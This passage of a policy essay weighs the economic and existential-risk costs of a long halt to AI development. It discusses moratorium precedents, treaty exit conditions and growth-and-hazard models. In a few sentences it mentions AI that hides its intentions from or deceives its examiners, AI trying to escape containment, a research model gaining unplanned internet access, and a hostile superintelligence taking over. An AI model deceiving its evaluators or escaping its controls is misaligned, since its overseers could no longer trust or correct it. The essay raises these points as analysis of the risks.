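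It would still be risky to assume that judgment will remain a human task. Models have gone from poor to borderline at designing tests in about a year, and stagnation is a problem for the next century or two, so they have time to improve. The 2026 evidence suggests that existing AI cannot do all of research, but that further development could well produce AI that can.

### Laboratories and productivity statistics

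In experimental science, AI has shortened the early stages of research more clearly than the later ones. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design a molecule against it. The company said in 2021 that this had taken about 18 months. In 2025 it published results from a 71-patient trial in which those on the highest dose improved while those on a placebo got slightly worse. The clinical work took much longer than the design, and a trial that small cannot establish that a drug works.

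Good evidence from industrial laboratories is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) attracted wide attention by reporting that an AI tool helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more new materials. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data, so the finding should be disregarded.

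The effect on the wider economy is also hard to see. Hong and colleagues think that AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because a person still has to check and fix work that meets 65 percent of the requirements. A small improvement can matter a lot if it makes the output usable without correction. Epoch stopped testing models on basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

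Productivity statistics cannot yet show whether AI will restart or sustain growth, because a discovery made in 2026 might take ten years or more to become a widely used product. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors. The lack of an obvious boom so far is therefore weak evidence against a large effect later, though it counts against forecasts of the fastest growth.

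### If AI development stopped now

Advanced AI is necessary for escaping stagnation only if nothing else, including existing AI, can keep research effort growing. Under a halt, firms could spend decades finding new uses for existing models, building better tools around them and reorganising work to suit them.

The estimates closest to this situation are for older models. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that then-current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over ten years if nearly everyone adopted them. In January 2026 it lowered the figure to 1.0 to 1.2 points to account for tasks the models fail. An extra point a year for ten years would make output per hour about 10 percent higher. Anthropic has a commercial interest in high estimates, but its models have become much more capable since then.

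Under more generous assumptions, existing models would eventually take over a third of all working time, and everyone displaced would move into work that AI could not do. Output would then rise by up to 50 percent. This would be a one-time gain, equal to about 40 years of growth at 1 percent.

Existing models could also speed up research. If they did a quarter of the research in every field, close to the share that Claude leads at Anthropic, the ceiling in the example above would rise only from 1.9 to 2.1 times today's technology. Most sciences suit AI less well than AI research does, so even a quarter may be optimistic without further AI development.

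These ceilings are too low if large amounts of AI work can make up for scarce human work. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in AI work always adds 0.25 percent to research effort, and a 1 percent increase in human work adds 0.75 percent. If people run 10 percent more AI each year, with no improvement in the models, while the number of human researchers falls by 1 percent a year, research effort grows by 1.75 percent a year. With β at 3, technology then grows by almost 0.6 percent a year, about as fast as US total factor productivity has grown recently.

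Advanced AI could more plausibly restart progress in mathematics than in medicine. A thousand attempts at a proof can partly replace a mathematician's sense of which approach will work, because checking each attempt takes so little effort. New drugs would still have to be tested on patients in trials that last years, however many AI proposed. Computing power also could not grow by 10 percent a year forever, since it would have to increase almost 14,000-fold in a century.

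The effect of a halt on growth therefore depends on its terms as well as its length. If governments stopped only the training of more capable models, people could keep adding chips to run more copies of existing models, and growth might continue for a long time. A ban that also restricted chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, would prevent much of that expansion.

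## Whether a temporary AI halt would become permanent

Even the strictest halt would do little to prolong stagnation if it lasted only a few years, because growth fades over decades. Suppose that technology grows by 0.6 percent a year today, β is 3 and λ is 1. Suppose also that the number of researchers stays constant for 60 years, roughly until the world's population peaks, and then shrinks by 1 percent a year. Without advanced AI, growth would be 0.55 percent after five years, 0.32 percent after 50 years, 0.15 percent after a century and 0.04 percent after two centuries. The early figures are probably too low, since the number of researchers is still rising.

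A century-long halt would therefore span most of the slowdown. The case against a short halt depends heavily on the chance that it would last longer than intended.

### Barnett's case

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of a legal restriction on advanced AI that would have no fixed end and would delay the spread of such AI by more than ten years. This differs from the chance that a temporary halt becomes permanent, because his estimate could include an eleven-year restriction or one that governments had intended to be open-ended from the start.

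Barnett described three ways a halt could become permanent. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a halt they had meant to be short. Or they could leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could do it.

Barnett expects a temporary halt to be extended by default, and people who support only a brief halt have the most reason to worry about this. If governments demand proof that a new AI is safe before they lift the halt, developers may never be able to provide it. Many researchers fear that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, so good behaviour in tests would not prove that it was safe. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, might also want to keep the halt.

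Regulators rarely demand strict proof, however. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered 23andMe to stop selling genetic health reports, and in 2015 it allowed one test after the company supplied evidence that the test worked. Governments could likewise accept good evidence that AI is safe. They would probably want much stronger evidence than the FDA did, because an AI, unlike a genetic test, could deceive its examiners, and a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible.

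Barnett adds that a halt could get harder to lift the longer it lasted. If chips kept improving during the halt, developers could train far more capable AI as soon as it ended. Governments that foresaw such a jump might prefer to delay lifting the halt, which would make the eventual jump bigger.

### Earlier moratoriums

Barnett sorts earlier moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. Several fit these categories less neatly than he suggests.

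The best example of a halt that ended is the one on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Researchers at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules matched to the danger, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. As with AI, stopping meant giving up very promising work. But biologists could use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, whereas advanced AI might try to escape its containment.

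Barnett's examples of moratoriums that ended quickly also include the 2014 US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or deadly in order to study them. It lasted more than three years and stopped only federal funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Scientists had earlier announced a voluntary 60-day pause on bird flu experiments, in January 2012, and it lasted a year. The US government suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again in May 2025. Short halts can evidently last longer than planned or be reimposed without becoming permanent.

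Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for a halt between military rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The moratorium had therefore collapsed before the 1963 test ban treaty, which Barnett describes as codifying it. The treaty has lasted, but it banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the rivals could keep improving their weapons by testing underground. After signing, the United States carried out more tests than it had before. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

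Bans on human cloning and inherited gene editing have held up better. Since late 2015, a provision in the annual US spending law has barred the FDA from considering trials that would edit the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy. This temporary restriction lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done repeatedly. But these bans require little sacrifice, since few people want a cloned child and no country has fallen behind its rivals by forgoing cloning. A ban on advanced AI would mean giving up enormous profits and possibly military power.

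Germany's moratorium on nuclear power is Barnett's best example of a temporary halt that was extended. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government took the oldest reactors offline for three months. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Barnett leaves out that Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, which Merkel's government had weakened a few months before the accident. The moratorium therefore returned the country to an earlier plan that had strong public support. Germany could also get its electricity from other sources, while a world short of researchers would have no obvious substitute for advanced AI.

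In the United States, nuclear power stayed legal, but its capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Barnett blames this partly on regulators who kept tightening the rules. Slowing electricity demand and rising construction costs also led utilities to cancel reactors, even before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and cheap gas later gave them an alternative. Companies are eager to build AI, so they would resist strict rules much more than utilities did.

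Barnett chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't estimate how likely an AI halt is to become permanent by counting them. The cases most like AI are recombinant DNA and nuclear testing, where stopping meant giving up something very valuable. In both, the work continued in some form within a few years. This is modest evidence that an AI halt would not become permanent.

### Why people might keep postponing

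Bostrom describes how people could extend a halt indefinitely without deciding to make it permanent. He compares them to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. People tend to give immediate drawbacks far more weight than distant ones. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, they may say "not today", set a new date, and then postpone again.

A temporary halt can become permanent even if everyone has consistent preferences. Suppose the people in charge are usually healthy and not very old, so they personally gain from waiting a few decades for safer AI. After those decades, younger people will have replaced them and will have the same reason to wait.

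The length of a halt depends heavily on how reluctant each set of decision-makers is to end it. Suppose governments review a halt every three years. If each review has a 10 percent chance of ending it, the halt lasts 30 years on average and has only a 3 percent chance of surviving a century. If the chance at each review is 2 percent, the halt lasts 150 years on average and has about a 50 percent chance of surviving a century. In practice the chance would change over time. It might rise as safety research advanced, or fall as people got used to a world without advanced AI.

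Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep AI from being postponed forever. He worries more that this could happen under a single dominant power, or under an international body with broad discretion over when to proceed.

### Company pauses, national moratoriums and global bans

A pause is least likely to become permanent when a leading developer pauses by itself. The company can use some of its lead for extra safety work, and Bostrom points out that the pause will normally end once a competitor catches up. He also notes that the leaders are only a few months ahead, so they have little time for this work.

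OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short and voluntary. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

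These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop to fix a specific problem and then resume. They are weak evidence about treaties, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to restart and could do so whenever it was satisfied. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to agree that the danger had passed.

A national moratorium could last longer because no company could end it. Bostrom thinks the risk of it becoming permanent is smaller if officials adopt it as a practical measure, and larger if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. Developers in other countries could continue, though, and their progress would pressure the government to lift the moratorium. Congress could also repeal the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

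Bostrom considers a global prohibition the kind of halt most likely to become permanent. If it worked, AI development would stop everywhere, so no country would have to worry about falling behind, and none could demonstrate that advanced AI was safe.

He thinks a pause could go wrong in more than a dozen ways, one of which is becoming permanent. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when pausing would help more. Governments might exempt military projects, so that AI research moved into less open programmes, or impose paperwork that did nothing for safety. Developers could move to less careful countries or work in secret. A campaign for a pause could polarise the public and unite AI companies against safety advocates. A pause could also cause a recession, or require policing that pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

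Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and many of them are bad for reasons unrelated to stagnation. For example, if developers continued in secret or moved abroad, the halt would fail and advanced AI would still arrive, perhaps controlled by more dangerous groups. The same halt cannot both fail in this way and cause centuries of stagnation, so its opponents should not count the full harm of both against it.

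### How competition and cheaper computing wear down a ban

A long halt would be hard to enforce partly because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, progress at that pace would cancel the increase within about a decade. But he assumes chips would keep improving as quickly under a ban, which is doubtful if the ban stopped chip makers from selling to their biggest customers.

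Better algorithms are a greater problem for enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, developers would need about 1/59,000 as much computation. A limit on computation alone would therefore soon stop working, and ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI.

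For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better algorithms. They think governments could enforce the ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The ban could slow progress a great deal, but a few people with ordinary equipment could still work on new approaches undetected.

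The first country to break a ban might also become enormously rich. Barnett points out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the reward for being one is much smaller. He thinks a halt of more than a few decades might be possible only under a global police state. He acknowledges that one can take this either as a reason to doubt that a long halt is feasible or as a warning about what people would have to give up for one. The more a long halt depends on such a state, the less likely it is to happen by accident, since governments would have to build the state first.

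Arms control treaties give a rough idea of how long rivals can cooperate. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit defences against ballistic missiles lasted 30 years, and their 1987 treaty to give up intermediate-range missiles lasted 32. Neither had an end date, and both ended when the United States withdrew, in 2002 and 2019. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships from 1922, expired in 1936 after Japan refused to continue it.

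Some agreements last longer. No country has withdrawn from the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Moscow had violated it. If a secret AI programme violated a ban and succeeded, the halt would be over for everyone.

A century also includes 25 US presidential terms. If the United States had a 5 percent chance of withdrawing from the halt in each term, it would have only a 28 percent chance of staying in for the whole century, and China would have to stay in too. A halt of ten to thirty years therefore seems far more plausible than one of a century or more, unless a world government enforced it.

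### What it would take to lift a treaty

An AI halt would be less likely to become permanent by accident if the treaty imposing it included conditions for its own end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for such conditions in earlier arms control and environmental treaties. None of the treaties specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end, and they mostly set rules for countries that wanted to leave early.

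The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, is a good precedent for a fixed term that became indefinite. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. However, it was easier to extend than an AI halt would be, because it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit the computation used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the member countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Governments would have to act to keep the halt going, whereas a treaty without an end date continues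 if they do nothing.

Good conditions for lifting a limit on AI are hard to write. A fixed period, such as five years, is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to judge. Finke also warns that companies might meet the wording of a condition without reducing the danger. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, people who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident.

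Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect that a halt might need to last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse, a cautious AI project under global monitoring, and agreement among experts that the alignment methods work on superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition is reasonable, but each also gives countries another reason to keep the halt in place. The 2025 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed also requires "strong public buy-in", so voters could keep superintelligence illegal even after scientists were satisfied.

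MIRI's draft agreement has no end date, and neither does *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on their book's website. Both drafts allow a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. But during those months, the country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it left, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.

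Countries that wanted to lift the halt would have to change the treaty together. In Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, a single country can block an amendment. If 190 countries joined and each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 85 percent. Under MIRI's version, an amendment needs only the consensus of an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. That makes the halt much easier to lift if both countries want to, but either could keep it in force.

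Both drafts offer an easier way to relax the rules than a formal amendment. They ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, but officials could raise that limit, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) retains. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, a majority of a 15-member council would have to approve the change. Two thirds of the council could also permit larger training runs for safe purposes such as medical technology. AI could then keep helping some sciences during a long halt, although the core ban on superintelligence would remain.

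### The exit that Yudkowsky and Soares want

Supporters of a very long halt do not necessarily want it to be permanent. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide". But in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on their book's website, he and Soares answer no. They expect researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or someone would get around the ban. They also think a permanent ban would be a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

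Their preferred way to end a halt is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely on the first try. They write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but they think today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and could not reliably tell whether they had found one.

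This plan would take decades, because the enhanced children would have to grow up before they could start on the problem. A 50-year halt that began in 2030 would end in 2080, shortly before the world's population peaks in the United Nations' projection. In the example at the start of this section, growth would have fallen by about half by then, but the number of researchers would not yet have started to shrink.

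The plan could also fail if enhancement proved too difficult or governments banned it. Yudkowsky and Soares say other routes are possible but consider this one the most promising. If the plan failed, the world would have to find another way to make AI safe, lift the halt despite the danger, or keep waiting while the number of researchers fell.

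## Whether stagnation prolongs exposure to other existential risks

While the world waited for safer AI, it would still face nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers that do not come from AI. Some of these could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. If advanced AI would protect people from these risks, a long halt would leave them exposed for longer.

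### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk accumulates with each year spent in a given condition. As long as countries keep nuclear weapons, for example, every year brings some chance of nuclear war. People face a transition risk once, when they move from one condition to another, for example by building the first superintelligence. A year's delay adds a year of state risk, but it can reduce the transition risk if people use the year to prepare.

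MacAskill worries that technology could stall at an unsustainable level. A world stuck with 1920s technology would have kept burning fossil fuels until they ran out or badly damaged the climate. The equivalent today would be a world where people know how to engineer a deadly virus but not how to stop one from spreading. If research then faded, they would still be able to make the virus but might never develop a defence against it.

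Old technology stays dangerous even when nobody improves it. The *End Notes* suggest about one accidental infection a year for every 250 full-time workers in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and these laboratories would presumably stay open during stagnation. War also remains a danger. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whom MacAskill cites, calculated that even with a 2 percent chance of a major war each year, there is about a one in four chance of 70 years of peace. The peace between great powers since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

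### How the danger adds up

If the hazard, meaning the chance of a catastrophe each year, is h, the chance of at least one catastrophe within t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t. The table shows this for three values of h. The mixed column uses MacAskill's illustration, in which stagnation has a 90 percent chance of lasting 200 years and a 10 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

| Hazard per year | 50 years | 200 years | 10,000 years | Mixed | Average length (1,180 years) |
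|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | almost 100% | 26% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 63% | 8% | 11% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 10% | 1% | 1% |

The last column gives the risk if we treat the average length of stagnation as its actual length. This overstates the risk greatly at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and somewhat at 0.01 percent. Lost income keeps adding up as stagnation continues, but the risk levels off because a civilisation can end only once. At 0.1 percent a year, it has very probably ended within 5,000 years, so another 5,000 years add almost nothing to the risk.

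In the *End Notes*, MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation ends this century at 0.1 to 1 percent, excluding a takeover by misaligned AI. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, that is roughly 0.0013 to 0.013 percent a year. Applying this annual risk to his probabilities for how long stagnation might last would give a total risk of about 1.4 to 10 percent, at least nine times his estimate for this century. At least three quarters of that total risk comes from the one in ten chance that stagnation lasts 10,000 years.

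Shorter stagnations carry less risk. If 2 percent of stagnations lasted 10,000 years and the rest lasted 400 years, which is close to what Lifland expects, the risk would be about 0.7 to 6 percent. A 50-year halt would add less than 0.7 percent even at MacAskill's highest hazard rate.

All these figures are based on a constant hazard, but people can reduce the hazard without new technology. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled many of theirs. The hazard could also rise during stagnation if more people learned how to make dangerous pathogens.

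### Why faster growth might reduce the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further than MacAskill and argue that permanent stagnation makes a catastrophe certain. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, so they write it as δ(A). The chance of never having a catastrophe is

e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) dt

X is the hazard added up over all future time. If the hazard never drops below some fixed positive level, X grows without limit and the chance of lasting survival is zero. Lasting survival therefore requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. A fall in proportion to 1/t is too slow.

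Humanity is likely to have a very long future only if existential risk becomes extremely small. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that humanity survives for another billion years. Even that requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century.

X can also be added up over levels of technology instead of years. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time the world spends there, so

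X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Faster growth makes dA/dt larger and X smaller. Suppose that technology has to double before the world is safe, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year until then. At 2 percent growth, the doubling takes 35 years and the total risk is 3.4 percent. At 0.2 percent growth, it takes almost 350 years and the total risk is 29 percent.

In this model, if the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth, so faster growth cannot make one more likely. Faster growth can still look like a mistake at the time because it brings dangerous technologies sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

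Catastrophe is certain only if stagnation never ends. If stagnation lasts two centuries, the size of the hazard matters much more, and a hazard of 0.01 percent a year adds up to a risk of only 2 percent.

### How richer societies buy safety

The simple model does not explain why the hazard would ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to make life safer, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for early detection of pandemics. In this version, new technology always raises the hazard unless the government responds.

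A poor society badly needs its consumption, so it gives up none for safety. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. They eventually give up enough consumption to make the hazard fall, although their consumption still grows each year. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have also looked for it in the relation between income and pollution.

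Lasting survival is possible in this model only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's well-being than the doubling before it. Common economic estimates meet this condition. In a simulation with 2 percent growth and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, the hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines. Humanity's chance of lasting survival in this simulation is 65 percent. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If technology and the hazard stayed at today's level for 200 years before growth resumed, the chance would fall to about 53 percent.

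The simulation's starting hazard matches a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change and is almost eight times MacAskill's highest estimate. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how growth and safety might interact than about how much danger a halt would add.

With the same settings, survival also requires technology to eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time. In the idea equation, with a constant number of researchers and β at 3, technology grows roughly as the cube root of time. If both models were right, a world with a constant number of researchers or a shrinking population would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

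### When faster growth adds danger

However, stagnation also stops people from inventing new weapons. The historian Ian Morris, cited in the *End Notes*, estimated that humanity's capacity to wage war grew 50- to 100-fold over the twentieth century. Much of the non-AI risk that MacAskill sees this century comes from automated weapons and technologies nobody has invented yet, so the hazard during stagnation could be well below the average his estimate implies.

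MacAskill replies that the risk during stagnation only adds to the total, because once growth resumed, people would still have to face every danger they had postponed. This is a good reply if stagnation ends and later generations are no better prepared, but if stagnation is permanent, the new weapons are never developed.

The answer changes if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from living with it. Suppose each doubling of technology carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Ten doublings then carry an 18 percent risk, whether they take 350 years or 3,500. But in the earlier example of a shrinking population, technology levels off at 1.9 times today's level, so it never doubles and the total risk stays below 2 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that complete stagnation is the safest path when all the danger comes from invention.

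Speed matters again if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another. If doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, the world develops the same technologies in half the time but with twice the total risk. If it makes each year only 1.4 times as dangerous, the total risk falls by about 30 percent.

Good policy makes faster technological progress more likely to reduce existential risk, provided that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects people against every laboratory, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their model exaggerates the protection that shared measures like wastewater testing provide.

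They also assume that all technologies speed up together, and they show that faster growth can be disastrous otherwise. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of growth, so the hazard is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows with the square root of time, humanity may survive forever, but if it grows with the square of time, a catastrophe is certain. AI could resemble this example if companies can make models more capable much faster than governments can learn to regulate them.

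An AI halt would affect AI directly and the rest of science indirectly. The general case for faster growth is a reason to worry about the indirect effect, but it does not show that AI itself should advance faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes society safer in their model.

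### Whether the danger will fall

Stagnation can keep humanity from reaching safety only if safety is achievable. Under the time of perils hypothesis, it is, because existential risk is high now but will fall greatly once safer technology exists. If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and then almost disappears, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving the dangerous period. If stagnation extends that period to five centuries, the chance drops to 33 percent.

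The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall in existential risk. In *High risk, low reward*, he shows that if the risk stays at 20 percent a century forever, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries. Stagnation would not change that figure, but it could lengthen humanity's future if new technology would make the world permanently more dangerous. If stagnation kept the risk at 0.01 percent a year, for example, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, compared with 1,000 years if progress permanently raised the risk to 0.1 percent a year.

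Thorstad finds the hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power too vague. He grants that governments could give future generations more weight, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. He also doubts that settling other planets would help soon enough. Settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total natural existential risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

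Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best for the time of perils. He criticized a 2020 version, written by Aschenbrenner alone, in which the danger came from consumption. Thorstad objected that engineered diseases and AI are dangerous because of advances in technology, not because people consume more. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism.

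Two of Thorstad's other objections still apply. Safety research can be dangerous, since a technology that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. And countries that pay for global safety get only part of the benefit, so they will probably spend too little on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. A rich but divided world might therefore stay dangerous for a long time.

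Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by helping a single authority prevent every catastrophe. The stagnation argument relies on a similar possibility, so his objections weaken the general claim that growth brings safety more than the specific claim that advanced AI would.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Suppose safe advanced AI would end all other existential risks, and unsafe AI would itself be an existential catastrophe. Let p be the chance that AI built now would be safe, and h the yearly hazard from everything else. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is the chance of surviving until people build the AI, multiplied by p.

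Waiting another year reduces the chance of surviving that long by the fraction h. It also gives safety researchers time to raise p. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, waiting is worthwhile as long as p grows by a larger percentage each year than h. In symbols, the time to stop waiting comes when

(dp/dt)/p = h

If a year of research raises p from 50 to 51 percent, that relative increase of 2 percent is 200 times a hazard of 0.01 percent, which makes the case for waiting very strong.

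The best waiting time can be decades or even centuries. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, the best wait is about 65 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 2 percent. With a hazard of 0.01 percent, it is about 110 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 0.2 percent. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait at the 0.01 percent hazard grows to about 390 years.

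These waits are long enough for stagnation to set in, and safety research could decline along with other science. Once p stops growing, further waiting only adds danger. If safety research stalled with the AI risk at 10 percent, waiting another 200 years at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would lower the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 88 percent. A halt could itself slow safety research, because researchers could not experiment on more capable models.

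McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made a similar comparison using rough estimates. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he put the state risk from sources such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters at 0.003 percent a year. A year's delay would therefore reduce the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it added in state risk. Considering state risk alone, he thought the world could wait 1,000 years without much added danger.

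But McAleese advised against waiting for centuries, because other dangerous technologies would arrive in the meantime. Ord's estimates of the existential risk from engineered pandemics and other new man-made dangers besides AI add up to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. Aligned superintelligence might help people through the arrival of these technologies. Alignment research would probably also yield less each year as people solved the easier problems. At some point, then, another year of delay would add more risk than it removed. McAleese favored slowing dangerous technologies in general and speeding up protective ones.

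Stagnation partly undermines McAleese's argument against a very long delay. If progress in biology and nanotechnology also fades, many of those dangerous transitions will never happen. But he treats engineered pandemics as a one-off danger, although the danger would return every year once people knew how to make them. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 this century works out at about 0.034 percent a year, or 11 times McAleese's figure for all state risks. Even with that risk added, the benefit of a year's delay is about 27 times the harm, as long as alignment research keeps up the pace McAleese assumed.

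### AI as a source of state risk

These comparisons generously assume that safe AI would end the other dangers. An AI that reliably obeys its users could help some of them design weapons. If many companies and governments had such systems, someone might misuse one or build an unsafe successor in any given year, so advanced AI would add a state risk of its own. Waiting is dangerous only because of hazards that AI would remove, so if AI raised the total hazard, waiting would not increase existential risk in this way.

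A halt can create a state risk too. McAleese warns that as computing gets cheaper, superintelligence could come within reach of groups that cannot pay for safety research. If each year of a halt carried a 0.5 percent chance that someone would secretly build a catastrophic AI, the risk over a century would be 39 percent, about 40 times the risk from a background hazard of 0.01 percent a year.

The limits on chips and algorithms that Scher and colleagues propose would lower this risk, but they could also slow research on vaccines and other defences.

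## What slow growth and delay cost people now and in coming generations

Even if stagnation never led to a catastrophe, it would leave people much poorer than they could have been. A century of 2 percent growth multiplies income per person by about 7.2, while a century of 0.5 percent growth multiplies it by 1.6. The gap is smaller after 30 years, roughly one generation, when income would have risen 81 percent at the faster rate and 16 percent at the slower one.

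How much slow growth harms people depends on how rich they already are. The economist Benjamin Friedman (2006), in *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, notes that higher incomes bring longer lives, less disease and more literacy, but that these gains mostly stop once incomes reach 33 to 40 percent of the American level. Portugal's income per person was about half that of the US at the time, and the Portuguese lived as long as Americans.

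Many countries are still poorer than that, but stagnation at the technological frontier would not stop them from catching up. World income per person is a little over a quarter of the American level after adjusting for prices, so it could more than triple without any new inventions. Extreme poverty could therefore still shrink. But everyone, rich or poor, would miss out on the cures and technologies that nobody has found yet.

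### Whether stagnation makes people less tolerant

Friedman gives another reason why growth matters in rich countries. He argues that when most people's living standards are rising, a society tends to offer more opportunity, treat minorities and the poor better, and strengthen its democracy. He thinks this progress tends to reverse when living standards stall.

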